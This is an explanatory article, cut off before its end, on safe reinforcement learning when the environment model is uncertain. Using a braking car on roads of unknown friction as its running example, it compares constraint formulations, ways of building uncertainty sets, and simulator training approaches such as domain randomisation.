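# Safe reinforcement learning when the environment model is uncertain

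## Why a safety check needs a model of the environment

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent, such as the controller of a car or a chemical reactor, to do a task well while keeping harm within limits. In reinforcement learning generally, the agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that is high when the outcome is good. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car's situation as its own motion, its observations of the surroundings and its route. The policy outputs either a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, or direct steering and acceleration commands.

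The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. An environment model, written by an engineer or learned from data, describes those probabilities and is used to predict the next state. Model-based methods plan with such a model, while model-free methods learn from the rewards of past actions without one. Li and colleagues report that most research on motion planning for cars is model-free because accurate dynamics are hard to obtain in complex traffic.

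Safety enters as a second number. The cost c(s, a) is a charge for unsafe events, and the budget B is the most cost that the designer allows. With these two additions the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the discounted form that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses, the task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B

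where E is the average over all the ways an episode can unfold, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less.

Most work in safe reinforcement learning starts from a constraint on average cost, which allows occasional unsafe actions. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 0.01 per trip without discounting. A policy that crashes once in a hundred trips then satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same situation in a chemical plant, where every step into an overheated region incurs a cost. The constraint limits the average over many episodes but does not forbid any single excursion. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this problem, that a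 policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Stricter constraints exist, including some that apply at every step.

The CMDP is much older than concerns about the safety of machine learning. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of Markov decision processes with additional constraints to one chapter of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman, written when researchers were already solving the unconstrained problem with linear programming. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, both common concerns in telecommunications. All this work assumed that the transition probabilities were known. Reinforcement learning dropped that assumption, so an agent can do damage while learning how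 its environment behaves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed "safe exploration" among its research problems, while noting that it already had a sizeable literature and was arguably the most studied problem on the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) returned to the topic using two self-driving accidents. In both, US investigators had attributed the probable cause more to a lack of adequate safety measures around the vehicle than to the technical failures themselves.

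### Learning from violations

A designer with no environment model can still attack the CMDP. The typical way, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − B)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. While the average cost is above the budget, the algorithm raises λ, and the policy gives up some reward to lower the cost. Once the cost is below the budget, the algorithm lowers λ again. The agent only has to run episodes and add up their costs, so this method doesn't need a model of the environment.

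If only collisions carry a cost, an estimate of C(π) made by adding up observed costs stays at zero until the first collision. A car that learns to brake this way brakes too late, hits something, and brakes a little earlier next time. This is a good way to learn in a simulator or a video game, but not on a road. If the designer sets the cost budget to zero, the informative data come from collisions that the designer refuses to allow. Assigning a cost to near misses helps somewhat, but someone must already know how fast the car can stop to decide how near is too near.

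*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that common exploration rules either pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. Rules that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm, since consistently following a bad plan can be worse than taking random actions. Fulton and Platzer write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that most approaches to reinforcement learning guarantee neither the safety of the learned controller nor that of the actions taken while learning.

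A model-free policy that has learned to brake on dry asphalt depends on the friction of that surface as much as an explicit braking equation would, but nobody can read the friction value from the policy. On ice, the policy's braking distances will be wrong, and nothing in its training warns of this.

If a single error is unacceptable, a safety check has to reject a bad action before the agent takes it, which requires predicting where the action leads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes several remedies that rely on such predictions. An agent with a model of its environment can predict whether an action would take it outside a region known to be safe. If it also has a trusted policy, it can explore freely as long as that policy could still recover. For example, an aircraft can dive towards the ground if there is time to pull out of the dive.

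The fixed safety rules used in many working systems also rely on a model of the environment, though an implicit one. For example, a robot helicopter can be hard-coded to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, with no simulation running on board. Whoever chose the height that counts as "too close" had some idea of how fast the helicopter falls and how quickly it climbs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that such rules work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Under human oversight, the supervisor predicts what an action will do, and the check is only as fast as the supervisor. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it fails. The filter makes its predictions explicitly from a model, so it can be no better than that model.

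In Fulton and Platzer's simplest car model, position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate a, and the controller may choose either full acceleration or none. They state as a theorem that this car never rolls backwards if it starts with non-negative speed. The equations don't include the road, so the car always gets exactly the acceleration the controller chose. The theorem applies to real cars only on surfaces where this is true.

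### A braking car on a road of unknown friction

The road affects braking through the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the greatest force a tyre can exert to the load on it. If all the tyres of a vehicle of mass m brake at their limit on level ground, the braking force is μmg and the deceleration is μg, with g = 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, as the road-weather firm Teconer (2022) points out, so a lorry and a small car with the same μ stop in the same distance from the same speed.

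Each metre of full braking takes 2μg off the square of the speed. Leaving reaction time aside, a car at speed v therefore stops after

v²/(2μg)

and, turned round, the greatest speed from which it can stop within a clear distance d is √(2μgd). With 50 m of clear road that speed is 28.0 m/s (101 km/h) at μ = 0.8, 17.2 m/s (62 km/h) at μ = 0.3 and 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) at μ = 0.1.

The problem is a tiny CMDP. The state is the speed and the clear distance ahead, and the actions are to speed up, hold or brake. Progress along the road earns reward, and reaching the obstacle before the car has stopped incurs a cost of 1. The formula contains everything the car needs for its predictions except the value of μ, which is a hidden parameter, a property of the environment that the agent can't observe directly. Gentle driving reveals little about μ, because a tyre well below its limit delivers the requested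 force on both wet and dry roads. The estimation methods compared in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) all need high tyre slip to identify μ.

The best measurements here of the values a designer should expect come from Müller and Müller's *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*. Drivers braked hard at 32 points on a route in and around Berlin, which gave 2,080 measurements of deceleration with the anti-lock system working. There is less evidence for snow and ice. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating synthetic driving video, uses fixed values for flooded and snow-covered roads in its vehicle model. HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, an unsigned page by an enthusiast, lists peak values for most surfaces. The last column applies the formula above.

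| Road | Friction coefficient μ | Source | Safe speed with 50 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | Müller and Müller | 25.4–32.1 m/s |
| Dry road | 0.70–0.90 | Teconer | 26.2–29.7 m/s |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50–0.70 | HPWizard | 22.1–26.2 m/s |
| Flooded road | 0.34 | Chen and colleagues | 18.3 m/s |
| Snow | 0.24 | Chen and colleagues | 15.3 m/s |
| Hard-packed snow | 0.20 | HPWizard | 14.0 m/s |
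| Ice | 0.10 | HPWizard | 9.9 m/s |

These figures are good enough for a worked example but not for much more. Wallman and Åström, in *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, warn that every country has its own instruments and methods, so values from different investigations are not directly comparable. Even on a single route, Müller and Müller found almost no correlation between their dry braking tests and a standard skid pendulum (r = 0.07). The correlation was 0.61 for a truck that drags an angled wheel over wetted road. A car therefore could not get its own μ by looking up its road in a highway authority's records. Knowing the weather would not be enough either, because the possible safe speeds on dry asphalt alone span nearly 7 m/s.

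### The price of a wrong value

A car that acts on an assumed friction coefficient, μ_assumed, drives more slowly than necessary if that value is too low. On a road with μ = 0.8 and 50 m of clear view, 28.0 m/s is safe, but a car that assumes 0.3 drives at 17.2 m/s, and one that always assumes ice drives at 9.9 m/s. Conservatism is this loss of performance from avoiding actions that would have been safe.

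If the assumption is too high, the car starts braking when the obstacle is v²/(2μ_assumed g) away and doesn't stop in time. Over that distance the square of its speed falls by 2μg × v²/(2μ_assumed g), which is v² × μ/μ_assumed, so it hits the obstacle at

v√(1 − μ/μ_assumed)

If a car travelling at 20 m/s plans its braking for a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the true value is 0.4, it starts to brake 40.8 m from the obstacle but needs 51.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), so an error of 0.1 in the coefficient causes a serious collision. The result is worse if the car mistakes ice for dry road. With an assumed coefficient of 0.8 and a true value of 0.1, the brakes remove only one eighth of the kinetic energy before impact, and a car travelling at 28 m/s hits the obstacle at 26 m/s.

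Because of the square root, overestimating μ has a much larger effect than underestimating it. If the true value is 5 per cent below the assumed one, the car crashes at 22 per cent of its original speed, whereas assuming a value 5 per cent too low reduces the car's speed by only about 2.5 per cent. For errors of 20 per cent, the figures are 45 and 11 per cent. Impact speed rises fastest when the overestimate is small, so it is worth tightening the constraint by a safety margin, an allowance for model error, even when the estimate of μ is rather good. The size of the margin should depend on the kind of uncertainty it has to cover.

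### What the car does not know

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that remains even when the model is correct. Both appear in the equation with which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its environment:

xₜ₊₁ = f*(xₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

The next state x is a fixed but unknown function f* of the present state and action, plus noise w drawn again at every step. For the braking car, the average friction of this road today is part of f*. Loose grit, a repaired patch of road and slight changes in the contact between tyre and road are part of w, so two stops from the same speed end in different places.

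Suppose that the values of μ from full stops on one road vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single test stop gives an estimate of the road's average μ that is accurate to within about 0.05. After 25 independent stops, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.01, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. The value on the 26th stop will still vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05. Testing has nearly removed the epistemic uncertainty but has not reduced the aleatoric uncertainty, which only a margin can deal with.

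How much variation counts as chance depends on the model. Müller and Müller attribute the wide range of their dry-asphalt values to the different varieties of asphalt along the route. That variation appears random from street to street if the car's model only has a category for "dry asphalt", but a car with a map of surfaces can look most of it up.

In both cases so far, the equation is right and a number in it is uncertain. The designer can write v̇ = −μg, where v̇ is the rate of change of speed, allow every μ between 0.1 and 1.05, and be confident that the true model is in this collection, called the uncertainty set. This doesn't work when the equation leaves out a mechanism such as aquaplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyre off the road at speed and most of the grip disappears. For new tyres in puddles about 2 mm deep, HPWizard lists a friction coefficient of 0.50 at 50 km/h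 and 0.05 at 90 km/h. The source is weak, but the fall in grip with speed isn't in doubt, and no constant μ fits both numbers. Even without aquaplaning, friction on a wet road is a sum of parts that change with speed in opposite directions, according to a reference text from the National Academies Press, while on snow and ice the strength of the frozen layer limits friction.

More data does not fix this, and can make it worse. A car that practises in those puddles at 50 km/h will converge on μ = 0.50, with a shrinking error band. At 90 km/h it will then predict a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² but achieve only 0.5 m/s², even though its estimated epistemic uncertainty was almost zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the general problem that a system outside its training conditions performs badly and also overestimates its performance, so safety checks built on it may fail silently.

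A more detailed friction equation only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues let friction decline exponentially with the depth of water on the road, from 0.82 when dry towards 0.34 when flooded. This is a clear improvement on a constant, but the formula leaves out speed, so for a given depth the coefficient is the same at 50 and at 90 km/h. A cautious designer could instead keep the simple equation and extend the range of μ down to 0.05. The check would then cover the puddle, but it would limit speed to 7.0 m/s with 50 m of clear road, even on dry asphalt. The designer would also need to know beforehand that aquaplaning can reduce μ to 0.05.

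## Stating the constraint and bounding what is unknown

How low the range of μ must go depends partly on what the designer wants to guarantee. The model can leave out an occasional puddle if the designer only limits average cost, but not if the designer guarantees that the car never hits anything. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and complain that researchers have rarely analysed how they relate. For the braking car, the main choice is whether to limit the average cost, the probability of any violation, the cost of each step, or the average cost of the worst episodes.

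### Four ways to state the constraint

The CMDP's limit on expected cost, written without discounting and with Z for the total cost of an episode, is

E[Z] ≤ B, where Z = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)

A constraint on the probability of any violation counts bad episodes and ignores how long each violation lasts. Over an episode of K steps, with a tolerated probability δ, it is

P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t ≤ K) ≤ δ

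A limit at every step is stricter, because one bad moment breaks it:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ for every t, with probability 1

Tail risk usually means conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall. This is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and the designer keeps it below a limit L:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z, given that Z is among the largest fraction α of costs] ≤ L

Ten braking runs show how much these forms can differ. The car travels at 20 m/s and starts braking 45.8 m from the obstacle, a distance chosen so that it stops 5 m short if μ = 0.5. The cost is 1 for each tenth of a second, or part of one, that the car spends moving within the last 5 m. In eight runs μ is at least 0.5 and the cost is 0. In one run μ is 0.49, and the car enters the last 5 m at 2.8 m/s and takes another 0.59 s to stop, so the cost is 6. In the remaining run μ is 0.46, and the car enters at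 5.7 m/s, takes 1.25 s to stop and ends up 1.5 m from the obstacle, so the cost is 13. For simplicity, suppose that these ten runs are the only possible outcomes and are equally likely.

| Constraint | Value in the ten runs | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accumulated cost | 1.9 | 2 | Met |
| Probability of any violation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Not met |
| Cost at every step of every run | up to 1 | 0 | Not met |
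| Expected cost at every step | up to 0.2 | 0.25 | Met |
| CVaR, worst 20 per cent | 9.5 | 10 | Met |
| CVaR, worst 10 per cent | 13 | 10 | Not met |

With a budget of 1 and a tolerated probability of 0.2, the same runs would fail the limit on expected cost but pass the limit on probability. The fourth row, from the survey by Wachi and colleagues, is a weaker per-step limit that applies to the average over runs at each step. "Safe at every step" can therefore mean that every run stays within the limit at each step, or only that the average does, and anyone judging a system should ask which of these its designer promised.

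A limit on expected damage can allow individual episodes to far exceed it, as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. At each step, an agent chooses either "left", which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or "right", which ends the episode. If the constraint limits damage to 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If it limits only expected damage to 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, about one episode in six ends with no damage and another one in six with ten units or more.

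If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of any violation is still at most the expected cost, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. Designers can therefore turn a probability constraint into a budget that ordinary CMDP algorithms can handle, but the budget is more conservative than the original constraint. In the example, a bad run has 9.5 unsafe steps on average, so a budget of 0.1 unsafe steps would allow only about one bad run in a hundred, although the designer would have accepted one in ten.

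The two forms are equivalent if the first violation ends the episode, as a collision does, and costs are not discounted. With discounting, the CMDP bounds only a discounted probability of violation, as Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*. If γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a crash, so a budget of 0.01 allows nearly three trips in a hundred to crash at that step.

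For collisions, the probability form is closer to what a regulator or an insurer would count, but it is harder to optimise. Earlier methods mostly relied on the inequality above or on restrictive assumptions such as known linear dynamics. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), treats both forms as the average of a number calculated once per episode, and uses complete episodes to estimate how that average changes with the policy. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that this implementation did not meet all of their theory's assumptions.

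*Saute RL* (2022) describes a limit that holds with probability 1 as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. Such a limit may also be impossible to meet. If the model gives the noise w a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, every stop has some chance of violating the limit, however early the car brakes. Curi and colleagues guarantee safety only for a finite number of steps, and only with probability 1 − δ, because a system with Gaussian noise will eventually leave any bounded safe region. The length of the guarantee matters as much as δ. A car with a 1 per cent chance of a violation per trip has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a hundred independent trips.

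CVaR is useful when some violations are much worse than others. If CVaR_α is at most L, then at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above L, and the average cost is also at most L. But CVaR is hard to estimate because few runs fall in the tail. With α = 0.1, only one of the ten braking runs counts toward the estimate, and *BCPPO* (2026), a training method for tail risk, cites earlier work in which noise in the training signal can grow in proportion to 1/α. Fitting a Gaussian to the costs uses all ten runs but can give the wrong answer. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the ten runs has a worst-10-per-cent average of 9.1, while the real figure is 13. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports experiments in which a Gaussian tail underestimated the risk.

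Even a good estimate may not help if no policy for the task has a light tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 archived training runs, from four families of constraint, in which a simulated agent navigated among dense hazards. Safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The designer then has to accept less reward or change the task, for example by lowering the speed limit.

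### Why some knowledge has to come first

All four constraints refer to the true environment, which the designer doesn't know. The usual approach is to require the policy to satisfy the constraint under every model in the uncertainty set, which leads to the robust CMDP. A violation can still occur because the set doesn't contain the true environment, or by chance even when it does. If these have probabilities of at most δ_f and δ, the total probability of violation is at most δ_f + δ. For example, a set with 95 per cent coverage and a policy with a 1 per cent violation probability guarantee that the constraint holds with probability at least 94 per cent. Improving the policy further could raise this guarantee to at most 95 per cent.

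No amount of computation can replace the uncertainty set. Suppose a car has stopped safely from 20 m/s a thousand times, and its designer assumes nothing about how roads behave. Those stops are equally consistent with a model in which the brakes also work at 21 m/s and one in which they fail completely. They are also consistent with a model in which friction vanishes tomorrow, so even repeating a familiar stop requires assuming that the road has stayed the same. If the uncertainty set contains every possible model, then every policy is fatal under at least one of them, including doing nothing when the car is already moving.

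Curi and colleagues say they cannot ensure safety without any knowledge of the dynamics. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call safety without prior knowledge an ill-defined problem. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a definition of failure and recorded interactions with the environment. It needed 30,000 interactions to balance a pole on a cart and 4,000,000 for a simulated two-legged walker. The team collected these data without safety constraints, and the failures counted later exclude any that occurred during collection. On a real machine, someone would have to accept those failures or find existing logs.

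### Four ways to build the uncertainty set

The simplest set is a parameter range, such as every μ between 0.1 and 0.8. The designer can set it from published measurements or an engineer's judgement, without data from the road in question, but must assume that the equation is right and that the true value always lies in the range. For stopping before a fixed obstacle, only the lower end matters, so the car always drives as if on ice.

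A range fails when it leaves out a case that occurs. A designer who considers only dry and wet asphalt might set the lower bound on μ at 0.5 and allow 22.1 m/s with 50 m of clear road. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car would hit the obstacle at 19.8 m/s.

Intervals on transition probabilities suit problems with a limited number of states. The designer counts how often each action in each state leads to each outcome, then calculates a statistical interval for each probability. If 3 of 100 stops from a certain speed and distance end in a violation, the usual exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and a cautious designer assumes 8.5. The designer doesn't need an equation for braking, but does need data for every state and action that the policy might use. An action with no data has an interval from 0 to 100 per cent. Among 1,000 separate intervals with 95 per cent coverage, about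 50 can be expected to miss the true probability, so each interval has to be wider than it would be alone if all of them are to be correct at once.

The calculation assumes that the 100 stops are independent and that the recorded state contains everything relevant. Suppose 97 of the stops were on dry road and succeeded, and the other 3 were on ice and failed. The interval fairly describes that mixture of roads, but on an icy morning nearly every stop will fail. More stops from the same mixture would not help, because the state does not include the friction coefficient μ.

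A Gaussian process puts a band around a whole function. From a set of measurements it calculates a prediction f̂ at every point and a standard deviation σ that is small near the data and grows with distance from them. Curi and colleagues define their uncertainty set as all functions f for which

|f(x, a) − f̂(x, a)| ≤ β σ(x, a)

at every state x and action a, with β setting the width. They assume that the true function lies inside the whole band with probability at least 1 − δ_f. A Gaussian process can provide such a band from little data, but the computing time of the exact method grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

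How quickly the band widens depends on the kernel, a formula the designer chooses for how strongly the values at two points resemble each other. Its length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change much. For example, a designer might model μ on a flooded road as a function of speed, expect 0.5 ± 0.25 before seeing data, and measure exactly 0.50 at 50 km/h. With a common smooth kernel, a length scale of 100 km/h and β = 2, the band at 90 km/h runs from 0.31 to 0.69. HPWizard lists a value of 0.05 for aquaplaning at that speed, far outside the band. A length scale of 20 km/h gives a band from almost 0 to almost 1, which contains the true value but is so wide that the measurement at 50 km/h is useless for driving at 90. The designer relies on the smoothness assumption to extend measurements to untested conditions, so a wrong assumption can make the band too narrow or too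 wide there.

Neural networks can learn from far more data, and the usual way to estimate their epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. Each network trains on a different random resample of the data and predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution. The width of each distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. For example, five networks might predict speeds of 15.0, 15.1, 15.1, 15.1 and 15.2 m/s after one second of braking from 20 m/s, a standard deviation of only 0.06 m/s. From 40 m/s, where they have no data, their predictions might range from 32 to 39 m/s, so the designer would exclude that speed.

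This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. They share a design and much of their data, so they can all extrapolate in the same way. If the training data stop at 50 km/h, for example, all five may miss aquaplaning. A hidden parameter is a worse problem. If the inputs are speed and brake pressure, a stop on ice looks exactly like a familiar stop on dry asphalt, and the networks agree on the dry-road result. Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar input, but it can't show that the environment has changed if the input still looks familiar. *BCPPO* cautions that the value of its disagreement signal is neither the probability of being outside the training data nor a strict guarantee about tail risk. An interval with a stated coverage rate needs a further step, such as conformal prediction, which calibrates the interval on past errors.

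### Where a learned model can be trusted

Frauenknecht and colleagues propose using a learned model only in the "certain area", the set of state-action pairs where the model's ensemble agrees closely enough that epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. They restrict the model because a policy trained in it will exploit its errors. If the model wrongly predicts strong braking at high speed, the policy learns to drive fast and brake late. How much performance the policy loses on the real system depends on the worst mismatch between model and environment in the region the policy uses, and on how many steps ahead the model predicts. Instead of restricting the region, many earlier methods kept predictions short, which can make a policy short-sighted.

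Small errors can still add up inside the certain area. The group's prediction method, Infoprop, merges the networks' predictions into one estimate, giving more weight to those with less noise, and tracks how much uncertainty the remaining disagreement adds at each step. A simulated run ends when it leaves the certain area or when the accumulated uncertainty passes a second threshold. Ordinary ensemble predictions lack this correction and treat model errors as randomness. On a one-dimensional random walk, they greatly overstated how far the true system would spread, while Infoprop's predictions stayed close to the true spread.

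*All Models are Wrong* is a position paper, and its results come from companion studies by the same group. In one of them, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race with 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. This is evidence that the learned model was accurate enough to train in, but the experiment tested racing performance, not safety.

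Eisele and colleagues tested the certain area more directly. They compared predictions from the models of the first five rounds of one cart-and-pole training run with the simulator that served as the true environment. The test covered two slices of the four-dimensional state space, cart position against cart speed and pole angle against angular speed. They tested the same 32 actions in each state of an 81 × 81 grid per slice, for about 2.1 million comparisons across the five models. Every state-action pair inside the certain area had a one-step error below 0.01. The region of accurate prediction was considerably larger than the certain area, so the threshold excluded some usable pairs. New data enlarged the certain area over the five rounds.

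This is good evidence for a small system whose state the agent can measure completely. The test did not cover states outside the two slices or errors over many steps. The walker, which has 17 state variables and 6 actions, had no equivalent test. The safety threshold also came from the training procedure and has no stated probability of error. Frauenknecht and colleagues accordingly say that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee.

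The result doesn't hold for models that learn from camera images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, a widely used design that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They used four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task and an ensemble of five predictors. From each run, they took the ten starting states where the predictors disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. They predicted 50 steps ahead, ten times from each state, and replayed the predicted actions in the simulator to measure the true error.

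Prediction errors grew over the 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement between the networks stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift back towards situations common in its training data, where the networks agree. The models also overestimated the reward. In a driving model of this kind, an imagined skid could turn back into normal driving after a few steps, and the falling disagreement would make it look as if the danger had passed.

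Part of the measured error could come from the extra network that translated the internal state back into body positions, but probably not all of it, because predictions that received fresh images at every step remained accurate from familiar states. The evidence for the attractor is weaker because it rests on plots that the researchers describe as observations, not definitive findings. For a camera-based car, disagreement is still informative about the next step, but low disagreement late in a long prediction should not count as evidence of safety.

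### Unknowns that vary together

With several unknowns, the easiest set to define allows every combination of their values, including unrealistic ones. Suppose the car follows a lorry, both at 20 m/s, and must be able to stop if the lorry brakes as hard as it can. If the friction coefficient μ can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8 for each vehicle, the worst case puts the car on ice and the lorry on dry asphalt. Their stopping distances are then 204 m and 25 m, so the car needs a gap of 178 m plus the distance it covers while reacting. But the two vehicles share a road and its weather. If their friction coefficients always lie within 10 per cent of each other, the required gap falls to 19 m plus the reaction distance. Probability intervals have the same weakness when each state can take its own worst value, even though a single μ governs all of them.

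Cold weather can both freeze the road and harden the tyres, so these two unknowns are linked. Suppose hardened tyres multiply the available friction by 0.7. On a cold day both effects can occur together, and the car has to allow for the combination. Modelling this link helps on a warm day, when a thermometer reading rules out both effects. If the lowest friction to expect is then 0.5, on a wet road, the car can drive at 22.1 m/s with 50 m clear. A designer who treats the tyres as a separate unknown must still multiply by 0.7, which reduces the speed to 18.5 m/s.

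Assuming that uncertain factors are independent is cautious only when the uncertainty set allows every combination of their values. If the designer multiplies their probabilities instead, the assumption can make a dangerous combination seem rarer than it is. For example, if ice and hard tyres each occur on one day in twenty, independence implies that they coincide on one day in 400. If cold causes both, they may coincide on one day in twenty.

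### What each choice allows a designer to claim

The table applies when the policy meets its constraint under every model in the set or, for an ensemble, in simulated runs inside the certain area. As before, δ_f is the probability that the set does not contain the true environment.

| Constraint | Uncertainty set | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost ≤ B | Parameter range | Average cost is at most B for every μ in the range. Single runs may cost far more. |
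| Expected cost ≤ B | Probability intervals | Average cost is at most B with confidence 1 − δ_f, for the mixture of roads in the data. |
| Violation probability ≤ δ | Parameter range | At most δ per episode for every μ in the range, if the noise model is also right. |
| Violation probability ≤ δ | Gaussian process band | At most δ + δ_f per episode of K steps, if the kernel suits the true function. |
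| Limit at every step | Parameter range | No violations, if the range is complete and the noise has a known bound. |
| Limit at every step | Probability intervals | No absolute claim from counts alone, because they cannot show that a violation is impossible. |
| CVaR_α ≤ L | Probability intervals | The worst fraction α of episodes costs at most L on average, with confidence 1 − δ_f, for the mixture of roads in the data. |
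| Any of the four | Ensemble disagreement | The constraint holds in the learned model. A claim about the real system needs separate tests. |

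## Training in simulation when the real parameters are unknown

Once the designer has an uncertainty set, they must find a policy that stays within its budget on the real system. Designers usually train the policy in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Let ξ be the simulator's unknown settings, such as the friction coefficient μ and the mass of the car. Let R_ξ(π) and C_ξ(π) be the expected reward and cost of policy π under those settings, with B the budget as before.

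| Training procedure | What it maximises | What it keeps within B |
|---|---|---|
| One best-guess simulator, ξ₀ | R_ξ₀(π) | C_ξ₀(π) |
| Many random simulators (domain randomisation) | Average of R_ξ(π) | Average of C_ξ(π) |
| The worst simulator (robust CMDP) | Lowest R_ξ(π) | Highest C_ξ(π) |

A single simulator is enough if its settings match the real system. In *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a car to drift round a racing corner at 30 m/s in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent earned a reward only if the car was still on the track after a set time, so it learned to maximise the probability of staying on. The team assumed that the vehicle's parameters were known. They also kept a margin by letting the car stray only 8 m from the centre line, although the track extended about 10 m from it. The trained policy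 took the corner safely from 20 starting states, but only in CARLA, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would handle a car with other tyres.

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting and textures, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. The ranges of these settings can be narrow when the designer knows the machine well. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent and mass by 5 per cent, and the policies then flew real drones without further training. Training a policy for a car that may drive on both ice and dry asphalt requires a range of the friction coefficient μ that spans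 a factor of eight. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very broad randomisation can include unsolvable situations, which make training less stable and the policy worse.

### An average within budget can hide a dangerous road

Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 0 on dry or wet asphalt, 0.1 on snow and 0.7 on ice, and training draws the four surfaces equally often. The average cost is 0.2, so the policy meets a budget of 0.25, even though its expected cost on ice is nearly three times that budget. If each crash has a cost of 1, a policy that crashed on every icy trip and never on the other surfaces would also meet the budget, with an average cost of exactly 0.25.

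Training tends to produce this kind of policy. An agent that can't tell the surfaces apart drives at the same speed on all of them. Driving faster earns more reward everywhere but adds cost mainly on ice, so the algorithm raises the speed until crashes on ice use up the budget.

The average also depends on how often the designer draws each surface. If one draw in twenty were ice, crashing on every icy trip would add just 0.05 to the average.

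*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows with a small example that averaging is only part of the problem. An agent chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the bold action leads there with probability 0.55 and the cautious one with probability 0.50. On the real system, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. The budget allows a probability of 0.55, so training always picks the bold action, and the real cost exceeds the budget. The 0.05 error is an illustration; the paper proves the result for any error up to 0.25. A robust CMDP over the same simulators would fail too, because they all share the error and none predicts a higher cost than the others.

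### Why the worst case is hard to train for

The robust CMDP is easy to solve for a car that only has to brake, because only the lowest friction coefficient μ in the range matters. The problem becomes hard when reward and cost have different worst-case models.

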